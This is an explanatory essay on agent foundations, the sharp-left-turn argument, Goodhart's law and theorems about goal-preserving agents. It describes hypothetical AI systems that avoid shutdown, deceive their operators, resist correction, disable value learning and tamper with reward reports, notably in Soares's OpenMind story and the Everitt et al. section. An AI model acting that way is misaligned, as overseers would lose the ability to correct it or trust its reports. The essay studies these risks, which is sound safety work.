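# Would a formal theory of agents hold when an AI's capabilities outgrow its alignment?

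## What is the claim, and what would it mean for a theory to be robust?

Formal agent theory is the mathematical study of what any goal-pursuing system would do, whatever it runs on. Some researchers in agent foundations, the field that develops this theory, expect current methods for making AI systems behave well to stop working once the systems' abilities reach far beyond their training. Many of these researchers have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They think an understanding of agents in general would still hold then. Critics doubt that the mathematics describes the AI systems that companies build.

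### Networks, goals and agents

Those systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, which turns an input such as a piece of text into an output such as a guess at the next word. Gradient descent sets these numbers by repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that reduces the network's error on its training examples (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). In symbols, each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the numbers, L for the error and η for the size of the nudge. Developers first train chat assistants to predict the next word, then train them further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. Tuned behaviour is behaviour that developers produce through this further training, using examples, feedback or rewards, and then check with tests.

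A large network has a vast number of parameter settings that fit its training examples perfectly but give very different outputs on other inputs. A test that uses the same kind of example cannot distinguish between them. Levine gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right instead. Nobody could see the difference until the coin was moved. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of which solutions a model with many redundant parameters tends towards as data grows, is one attempt to predict which setting training will produce, though its theorems cover an idealised learner and not gradient descent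 itself.

Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the right goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed it as how to create agents that behave as their users intend. One part of alignment is corrigibility, which concerns control. A corrigible AI accepts correction or shutdown by its operators without resisting or evading it.

"Agent" has a more exact meaning in economics and game theory. There an agent has beliefs about the world and a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and it picks whichever action has the highest expected number. The classic reason for describing agents this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four things about an agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences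 never run in a circle. They do not flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly. And mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and scale.

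The theorem does not restrict what u rewards. An agent that cares only about diamonds can satisfy the four conditions as well as one that cares about human welfare. As Levine points out, the classical agent has unlimited computation, which it uses to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large set of possible futures. Any real machine is a bounded agent, meaning that its computation is limited and it therefore makes mistakes.

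The name "agent foundations" goes back to MIRI's 2014 paper *Our new technical research agenda overview*, which the institute retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016. The paper listed supporting work on corrigibility, decision theory, reliable reasoning by self-improving agents and the learning of human values, among other topics. Because little was known about the design of future systems, the agenda focused on basic concepts that might be useful whatever the design. Two of these concepts matter especially for an AI that changes as it grows. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, and learning can replace those concepts. A reflectively stable goal is one that an agent would choose to keep if it could examine and rewrite itself or design a successor.

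In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair compares the work to the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing and others could figure out by thinking, without testing particular machines. Altair sees no use for experiments on current models because they do not yet show the phenomenon in question. But Altair concedes that the field has not settled which mathematical objects it should study.

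### The sharp left turn

The best-known statement of the worry is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares, then the head of MIRI, expects that some team will eventually produce an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He calls this moment the sharp left turn, and predicts that the AI's alignment will fail to generalise along with its skills. The more general thesis is that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills extend to situations far from its training while its intended goals or restraints do not. This could happen quickly, as in the sharp left turn, or slowly.

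He tells it as a story about an imaginary company, OpenMind. The company trains its AI in many video games and simulated worlds, and succeeds in getting it to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. It also trains the AI to let characters marked as operators remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft so that it learns to limit side effects, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. The training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but the training to accept shutdown no longer does. The AI starts avoiding shutdown and deceives its operators where that helps.

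To explain why one lesson should survive and the other fail, Soares starts by observing that many different tasks teach the same general skills. Accurate thinking helps a system with whatever it is learning to do, just as the same arithmetic works for apples and anything else people count. He therefore calls general capability an attractor well, a condition towards which training pulls a system from many different starting points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had made the same point in terms of feedback in 2022. He wrote that when a system holds a wrong belief, its predictions fail and gradient descent corrects the belief, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.

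On this view, goals get no such correction. Soares calls what the system is optimising for a free parameter of the attractor, and nothing comparable pulls it towards what the designers want. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, better reasoning may push a system towards having a utility function, but it does not determine which one. If a system's goal matches the intended one on every training case and differs only elsewhere, the difference produces no error for gradient descent to reduce.

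The last step of the argument is that growing skill actively undermines the restraints. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can achieve little once switched off. OpenMind's shutdown training taught the system a habit that opposes this reason. The habit may hold while the system reasons poorly, but Soares expects a better reasoner to override it, just as a person who learns arithmetic drops old mistakes in addition. This step depends heavily on the free parameter, because skill undermines a restraint only if the restraint is not part of what the system is optimising for. If accepting shutdown had become part of the goal, better reasoning would help the system to do it. Soares argues that nothing in ordinary training reliably makes it part of the goal. A later essay, *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, complains that readers keep missing this proposed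 mechanism and take him to be reporting only that skills have so far generalised better than alignment.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a follow-up from July 2022, Soares argues that much of an AI's gain in ability may not come from training. He is answering the objection that ability and values should develop together, because every step of training teaches the system a little about both how to succeed and what to value. Most of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. An AI that learned in a similar way would pick up skills while no training signal was acting on its goals. Its ontology might change at the same time, leaving its overseers with tools that can read only its old concepts.

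Human evolution is his central analogy. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. It gave them drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough in their surroundings. Humans later became able to reason about genes, but they did not adopt fitness as their aim. They invented condoms, and they would fight any attempt to replace the pleasure of good food with calculations of fitness. Their skills, meanwhile, carried over to tasks their ancestors were never selected for, such as building rockets to reach the Moon.

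Byrnes adds that people caused this change of surroundings themselves. As they accumulated knowledge, they created options their ancestors never had, such as birth control, ice cream and video games. Soares also uses the analogy to explain why he takes little comfort from language models that answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but he sees that as no reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to give up its hunger drive. Several writers, including Quintin Pope, deny that evolution is similar enough to the training of neural networks for the lesson to apply. Even by Soares's account, evolution is the only case available, so it can show that skills and goals may diverge in this way but not how often they would.

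He is describing intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Many readers took him to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself into a better AI. He says that this is one route to a sharp left turn, but that his argument does not need it. Humans outstripped the other animals without ever understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them.

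Soares considers what would refute his prediction. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability with no sharp left turn. He does not name these thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when they come. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, since most of the early evidence he expects is already in. The missing thresholds are a real weakness. By Levine's account, AI systems went from software tasks that take a skilled person seconds, in 2019, to tasks that take about sixteen hours, by May 2026, succeeding about half the time. Without named thresholds, there is no way to say whether that progress should count against Soares.

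### Understanding, not certificates

One reader of Soares's follow-up understandably concluded that people who want a mathematical theory of agents want a proof that a given AI is safe. The reader hoped that properties engineers had formally proved about a program would survive even if the program redesigned itself. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes a research programme with roughly this aim, which would open up trained networks, distil what they contain into formal representations, and reason about those by mathematical proof.

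Soares does not share the aim. In a footnote he calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like competence) "silly". He would call such a system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem needs "understanding and mastery" of minds, as opposed to a few clever ideas. He credits the theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant with working on poorly understood aspects of cognition. He also credits John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would form because, if it succeeded, engineers might still be able to find a given concept inside an AI whose ontology had changed. The research group Dovetail likewise writes of understanding "the nature of AI agents" in its mission statement, which *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* reproduces. *Please wonder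 about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, by a supporter, says that without agent foundations, or some other, equally good understanding of minds, there is no sound basis for expecting a very capable system to be aligned.

Proponents claim that a general theory of how agents work would still apply to an AI after its abilities had grown. "Still apply" can mean three different things, and people arguing about whether theory is robust often switch between them.

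### Truth, fit and construction

A theorem is a conditional statement that a certain conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. No increase in an AI's abilities can make a valid theorem false. In this sense a theorem is robust as long as its proof is correct, but people make mistakes in proofs. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes a digital signature scheme that its inventors published in 2007 with a proof of security. Two years later other cryptographers easily broke it because of an error in a four-page proof. A similar problem arose in agent foundations after Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, for proofs of limited length in 2019. He used it to show that two programs able to read each other's code would cooperate. In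 July 2026 an AI model that was checking open problems for Levine found a gap in the proof. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and other researchers have since proved a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A sound proof cannot show that its assumptions fit the more capable AI. MIRI's examples from cryptography show how a system can be insecure even when the proof about it is correct. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his system without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message would find the system much easier to break. Rabin's proof was correct, but his formal description of an attacker left out something that real attackers could do. A theorem about agents can fail in the same way if it assumes unlimited computation, fixed concepts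 or a single settled utility function, and if the AI that emerges from a sharp left turn has none of these.

One reader replied to Altair that mathematicians produce many elegant structures that describe nothing in the world, and that we have little reason to trust a theory about the first powerful AI if it yields no findings about humans or current AI models. Altair's comparison with computing does not resolve this objection. The theory of computation proved useful because real computers turned out to match its definitions closely, but whether future AI will match any definition of an agent is the question in dispute.

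The remaining question is whether anyone can build or train a system that meets the assumptions. Soares's own test case is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is far simpler to state than human welfare, and the mathematics of maximising it is understood, yet in 2022 he thought that researchers had basically no idea how to make a powerful AI keep to it. Another commenter on his follow-up described an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone if one parameter was high enough, and that would eventually at least match human intelligence. The commenter granted that the proof assumed realizability (roughly, that the true account of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers), that the design was intractable in its current form, and that it might need an enormously long training period. The commenter regarded these as problems for computer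 science to solve, but they are most of the work left before anyone could rely on the result.

Recent work is more explicit about the difference between what is proved and what an application must satisfy. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) studies agents whose capabilities evolve. It proves, with machine-checked steps, that regret grows more slowly than time for certain concrete designs. Regret is an agent's accumulated shortfall against a standard of comparison, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The result covers hard limits on resources, repeated growth and imperfect checking of changes. The paper also states the conditions a particular application must meet before the guarantee carries over. Anyone who alters how the agent generates, checks or carries out its changes must establish the relevant conditions again.

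OpenMind's test results stay true, just as a theorem does, because the AI did accept shutdown in those games, whatever it does later. The inference from the games to a new situation is the part that fails. A fair comparison between a theorem and tuned behaviour therefore doesn't set the theorem's permanent truth against the breakdown of a trained habit. It compares the inference from test results to a more capable AI with the inference from the theorem's assumptions to the same AI, which can also fail.

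A theory can also fit AI systems without helping anyone construct one with the right goal. If growing capability by itself pushed AI systems towards the mathematical ideal, the theory would describe them well even if nobody could choose their goals. It might then correctly predict that a system with the wrong goal would protect that goal from correction, without helping the system's operators install the right one.

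## Why would a theory hold where tuned behaviour would not?

Tests can mislead because a more capable AI searches more options and gets better at finding the highest-scoring ones, which are often unlike anything the tests covered. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) bases its case for formal theory on this effect.

Wentworth starts from the simplest plan for aligning an AI, in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and developers train the AI to pursue the good ones. He sees two ways this can fail. People sometimes label bad things as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even if the labels are perfect, goal misgeneralisation can leave the AI with the wrong goal. Neither problem seems terrible at first, because things that look good to people usually are good.

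Both get worse under optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores highest. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel. The story is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want) stops being a good one when someone optimises for it.

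Wentworth doesn't think every proxy must fail. He imagines engineers whose device leaks a radio signal, and who want the signal to reveal nothing about a secret inside. They might make sure that the signal has zero correlation with the secret. But correlation only measures straight-line relationships. If the secret A is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the signal is A², the correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up the signal can tell whether the secret is 0. The engineers could instead require zero mutual information, which for a secret A and a signal B is

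I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It equals zero only if the signal and the secret are statistically independent. Nobody who has only the signal can then do better than guessing, however clever the analysis.

Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under this much pressure a "True Name". He would like one for human values or, failing that, for corrigibility or "do what I mean". The search soon leads to questions about agents. In a comment under *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth imagines a researcher trying to express mathematically that Alice wants an apple. To define "wants", the researcher needs something like a utility function. The inputs to that function are variables in Alice's model of the world, so the researcher also has to define a world model. The researcher then has to connect the variable for the apple to an actual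 apple, or Alice might be content with just the sensation of seeing one.

### How much error can a proxy have?

Strong optimisation doesn't ruin every imperfect proxy. Suppose each option has a true value V, and a judge sees only a score S = V + X, where X is an error. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the score, so on average half of any high score is value. The score itself has a standard deviation of √2. If m(n) is the expected size of the largest of n standard normal draws, the option with the highest score has an expected value of

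½ × √2 × m(n) = m(n)/√2.

Since m(n) is about 2.51 for 100 options and 4.86 for a million, the winner's expected value is 1.77 in the small search and 3.44 in the large one. The judge does about 29% worse than someone who could see the true values, but searching more options always helps.

The error could instead have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example. Like the normal distribution, it has a single hump centred on zero, but an extreme error is only about eight times rarer than an error half as large. With this distribution, the winner's expected value falls from about 0.7 with 100 options to about 0.03 with a million.

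| Options searched | Best by true value | Best by score, normal error | Best by score, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 0.03 |

In the large search, some mediocre option nearly always has an error big enough to give it the highest score. The heavy-tailed error also has three times the variance of the normal one, but that isn't the main problem, because a normal error with the same variance would still give 1.25 with 100 options and 2.43 with a million. A tester who tried both scores on 100 options would find each clearly better than picking at random, and would have no warning of what happens at a million.

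Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is a general pattern. They model optimisation as accepting only options whose score exceeds a threshold t, and then raising t. The expected value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for it alone. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2.
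- Large values are sufficiently rarer than large errors, so that tᵖ P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

They also proved a result in the other direction. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, then the expected value of the accepted options grows without limit. The last condition holds for a normally distributed error but not for a t-distributed one.

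Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains the intuition, treating a score as the sum of value and error. With normal distributions, an outcome at least five standard deviations above the mean is over a hundred times rarer than one at least four above, so a high score most likely combines moderate value with moderate error. With heavy tails, it most likely combines an extreme amount of whichever component has the heavier tail with an ordinary amount of the other. Selecting for high scores therefore still finds high value if value has the heavier tail. Thomas and Kwa apply this to having an AI generate proposals for alignment research and keeping those that people rate highest. If the raters' errors have much heavier tails than the quality of the proposals, the top-rated proposal from a vast number will be no better on average than one picked at random.

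Another result from Kwa and colleagues is closer to how companies train chat assistants. Developers fit a reward model to human ratings, then train the assistant to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the original network. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the new and old networks give to each output. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the old network, some new network gets an average reward as high as you like with a penalty as small as you like. One such network raises the total probability of outputs with reward above t to c/t. These outputs add at least c to the average reward, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the old network's probability of a reward above t. Because the tail is heavy, this bound shrinks to zero as t grows. The new network then behaves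 almost exactly like the old one, but occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score.

This theorem doesn't require error and value to be independent. But it shows only that such networks exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely produce other networks. The two reward models they examined, both small by today's standards, appeared to have light tails. Capping the reward would also prevent the problem, though a cap can distort the goal when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

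Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. A research proposal that manipulates its reader gets a high rating because of its flaws, so the error in the rating isn't random. Thomas and Kwa replied in a comment that earlier papers had already covered cases where pursuing the proxy harms the goal. They wanted to show that things can go badly even when error and value are unrelated.

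That is a fair defence of the pessimistic theorem, but the optimistic one also requires the error to be independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of value. Even so, the expected value of the accepted options stays bounded however high the threshold goes, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors. They suspect that dependence of this kind explains why, in earlier experiments, outputs got worse when developers optimised too hard against a reward model.

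A simpler guarantee needs no probabilities at all. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth considers a proxy U that is within ε of the true value V for every possible option. Let x be the option that maximises U and y the one that maximises V. Then

V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε,

so the proxy's favourite is at most 2ε worse than the best option there is, no matter how hard anyone searches. He concludes that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". A proxy can be slightly wrong everywhere and do little harm, while one that is exact in every test and wildly wrong somewhere else can be disastrous.

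The best case for theory over tuned behaviour is that a proof has to list its assumptions and covers every case that meets them, including those nobody has thought of. Tests sample particular situations, and a capable AI may reach others. One commenter adds that a method with a good track record probably relies on many conditions that its past successes shared and nobody has listed.

### Do such definitions exist for alignment?

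Several readers thought Wentworth's example was less secure than it looked. One pointed out that engineers can't confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. If two fair coins each land heads, heads, tails, an estimate from those throws will find a strong relationship between them. Another reader noted that an adversary may combine the radio signal with other information. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the device's electricity use is a random bit, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when the two differ. Neither the signal nor the electricity use alone reveals anything about the secret, but someone who has both can work it out.

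Here, as with Rabin's encryption scheme, the mathematics is correct but the assumption about the attacker is false. One defender of Wentworth argues that the definition still helps, because it turns a vague worry about leaks into a specific question engineers can try to answer, and directs them to the assumption that failed. The same defender concedes that this isn't enough if the plan is to withstand unlimited optimisation. Another replies that the aim is to build an AI that helps keep the plan on course, not to contain a hostile one, so small flaws might be survivable.

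It is also unclear whether human values have a precise definition. One commenter argues that a person's preferences contradict each other and sometimes concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts, so an AI that understood them perfectly would still need instructions about what to do with them. Wentworth answers that a definition might only need to point at the right thing. Nobody has a formula for the value of a nail, but competitive markets and reputations get factories to make good nails, and economists can state mathematically when a competitive market works. He adds that biology looked hopelessly messy until he studied it. The market example is helpful, but another commenter replies that it fails if the factory owner becomes clever enough, which is the situation a definition for AI has to handle.

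Wentworth admits that people sometimes find robust methods without any theory. Markets produced good nails before economists could explain why, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone proved it. But people also got markets and ciphers badly wrong many times, and could try again. To meet his demanding standard for a True Name, researchers must show, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems meeting the definition have the other properties people expect of the concept. Nobody has yet done this for corrigibility or human values.

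How much anyone needs such a definition depends on how fast the pressure on an AI to resist correction rises with its ability, a rate one commenter describes as unknown. If the rate is zero, ordinary training is enough. If it is moderate, better oversight might be enough, and people need something like a True Name only if it is extreme. Wentworth shows why a high rate would be dangerous but doesn't estimate it.

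### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website, defends working on idealised problems first. Its characters live in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or a theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't end up there. Alfonso, a sceptic, expects pilots to keep the Moon in view and steer. He is baffled that Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever.

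Beth doesn't expect anyone to reach the Moon by cannon, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who knew how to get there would find it easy. She chose cannons because people already have good mathematics for them, whereas she can't even prove that a realistic rocket won't fly around the Earth in a square. The simple problem also forces people to be precise. When Beth points out a flaw in an elaborate rocket, its proposer can always reply that their rocket won't do that. If they describe a trajectory exactly, someone else can find the mistake.

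Beth also suspects that steering fins may stop working at great heights. Real fins do, because they steer by pushing against air. The fins stand for tuned behaviour, which works wherever engineers can test it but may depend on something that is absent higher up. The theory of orbits doesn't depend on air, and a theorem about an ideal rocket in a vacuum could be a good starting point for a real one with steering jets.

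Readers already know that Beth is right about gravity, so her argument looks stronger to them than it would to someone in her world. When Alfonso asks why the fins would fail, she puts off answering. Soares and his critics disagree about the matching question for AI, which is why training should stop controlling an AI's goals as its abilities grow. Real astronomers also had centuries of planetary observations to test their theories against. The dialogue gives a good account of how work on cannonballs could help someone reach the Moon, but it gives no evidence that aligning an AI resembles rocketry.

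### Altair's method and its precedents

Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that a theory of agents might apply to machines that don't exist yet. A computation is the same whether transistors, brass gears or a person with a pencil carries it out, and Altair expects agency to be similar. If so, theorems about agency would apply to neural networks and whatever replaces them. This could matter a great deal because a capable AI might invent new kinds of AI, as one participant points out in the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026).

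Altair also thinks researchers already have the information they need. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, Altair argues, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to work out what will happen. One open question is what fraction of AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. So Altair works by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems.

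But knowing the laws may not be enough. Mateusz Bagiński, commenting on *Agent foundations*, suggests that agents could be like complex systems, where theorists can prove some neat results but must simulate or observe much of the behaviour. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations for moving air but still need measurements and large simulations to forecast the weather.

In the 2026 discussion, a defender of the field says that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists. A critic accepts this but thinks that current systems still offer clues about which kinds of mind people are likely to build, and so which theorems will be relevant. Altair told critics that choosing conjectures involves constant worry about whether the assumptions match reality, and that any theory with strong claims would have to be tested in concrete applications. But after more than three years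 of work, Altair had no such theory to test.

Altair uses historical examples to show that this way of working can succeed. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. Cosmologists reconstructed the early universe without being able to experiment on it. Nuclear physicists got chain reactions mostly right on the first try.

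An anonymous critic replied that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest, and that physicists found their elegant laws by checking many candidates against experiments. The critic also suggested that physics may be the wrong comparison, because the study of agents could be more like biology or sociology, where neat universal laws are scarce, and that computation may be unusual in having such a tidy definition. The critic quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in support of part of this. Ngo then joined the discussion to say he had changed his mind and now thinks people should treat fields like sociology and ethics much more like physics.

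The commenter aysja defended the record of pure thought, citing Turing's machines, information theory and Leo Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that seems to defeat the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a method that rarely succeeds can still be worthwhile if its successes are important enough. The critic answered that experiments are for discarding failed ideas, and that a theorist who never runs any has no comparable way to find out that a theory is irrelevant.

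Two of these precedents are weak. Altair describes Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters pointed out that he was working on a problem in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide the truth of any mathematical statement. His success shows that a theory can come before the machines it describes, but it is a poor example of developing a theory to control a future technology. The nuclear case is even weaker support for working without experiments, because Enrico Fermi's group measured how neutrons multiplied in a series of smaller piles before starting the first reactor in 1942.

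Information theory is the closest match to what proponents want. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel, whether a wire or a radio link, has a maximum rate for reliable communication. Engineers took decades to find codes that came near this limit, and no code, however ingenious, has exceeded it. But to apply the theorem to a particular channel, engineers must measure how noisy it is. A theory of agents would similarly need a way to check whether a particular AI fits its definitions.

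These cases show that theory can succeed ahead of the technology it describes. They don't show how likely success is, because nobody has counted the theories that failed. They also differ from AI because people could check the theory against real machines or observations and survive being wrong. Nate Showell, another commenter, compares agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that is very hard to test. Altair rejects the comparison and says the goal is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

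The recent history of AI counts against the view that reliable technology must wait for theory. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that modern AI has advanced mostly through trial and repeated improvement, without the scientific foundations that mature fields have. Engineers could work this way because when a network failed to learn, they lost only time and money, and could adjust it and train another. Tuned behaviour could improve in the same way as long as its failures are visible and people can still correct the system afterwards. In Soares's story of OpenMind, the AI deceives its operators and avoids shutdown, so they cannot correct it and try again.

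## What has been proved about agents that keep their goals?

An agent that can rewrite its own program could, in principle, rewrite its goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would usually choose not to. Suppose an agent that wants to win chess games could become one that wants to collect stamps. It has to decide using its current goal, and by that goal the change is bad because a stamp collector would win few games. The stamp collector would be glad of the change, but it doesn't exist yet, so its preferences don't affect the decision.

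The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity and treated it as a case of instrumental convergence. He allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent may gain by changing its goals if other agents can read them and would treat it better for having different ones.

### The goal-preservation theorem

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. Their running example is a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. The interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1.

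In a made-up example, the agent chooses today whether to type the command, and plays one game tomorrow. Its present utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If it doesn't type the command, it will try to win tomorrow and succeed with probability 0.6. If it does, it will stop caring which moves it makes and win with probability 0.1. By its present utility function, keeping the goal is worth 0.6 and changing it is worth 0.1, so it keeps the goal.

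This result assumes that nobody rewards the agent for changing. If an opponent offered to concede a game today in exchange for the agent typing the command, changing would be worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 wins, and the agent would accept.

The reasoning also depends on the assumptions that the agent scores the future with its present utility function and foresees how its changed self would behave. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next policy, the rule by which it will choose later actions. Changing the utility function is one way of changing the policy. The agent takes the action with the highest value Q, and Everitt and colleagues compared three definitions of Q.

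Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far, a the action, and h′ the history one step later. The agent now has utility function u₁ and policy π₁, and the action would replace these with u₂ and π₂. E is the agent's expectation over what it will observe next. V(π, h′) is the value, calculated the same way, of letting policy π choose from then on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

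- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then: Q(h, a) = E[u₂(h′) + γV(π₁, h′)].
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself: Q(h, a) = E[u₁(h′) + γV(π₁, h′)].
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but knows that the new policy will be in charge: Q(h, a) = E[u₁(h′) + γV(π₂, h′)].

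With the numbers from the chess example, they come out as follows.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in general. For a hedonistic agent, installing the utility function that always gives 1 is optimal, because it yields 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest total available. For an ignorant agent, no rewrite changes the value, so it might seriously damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies whose actions are optimal by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches.

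The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the model gives every observation a positive probability, adopting that policy would have a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original one, so an agent that acts optimally would not adopt it.

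Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that rewrites itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never rewrites itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily, and it allows harmless rewrites, such as a faster version of the same program.

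The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do and can find an optimal policy. It also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has rewritten itself, which excludes the opponent's bribe. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since this leaves the utility function unchanged. The result applies equally to mistaken goals, so an agent with a mistaken goal would resist its designers' corrections. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, the agent would have a reason to turn the learning off.

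Everitt and colleagues say it is nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, because that is what its value function measures. The results for the other two agents are more informative. A hedonistic agent would abandon its goal even with perfect foresight, so intelligence alone doesn't make an agent preserve its goal.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

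A realistic agent compares policies by working out what each would do. It can't do this for a successor much cleverer than itself. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program. Its programmers can't do either, but they still have good reason to expect it to win, because they know it searches for winning moves.

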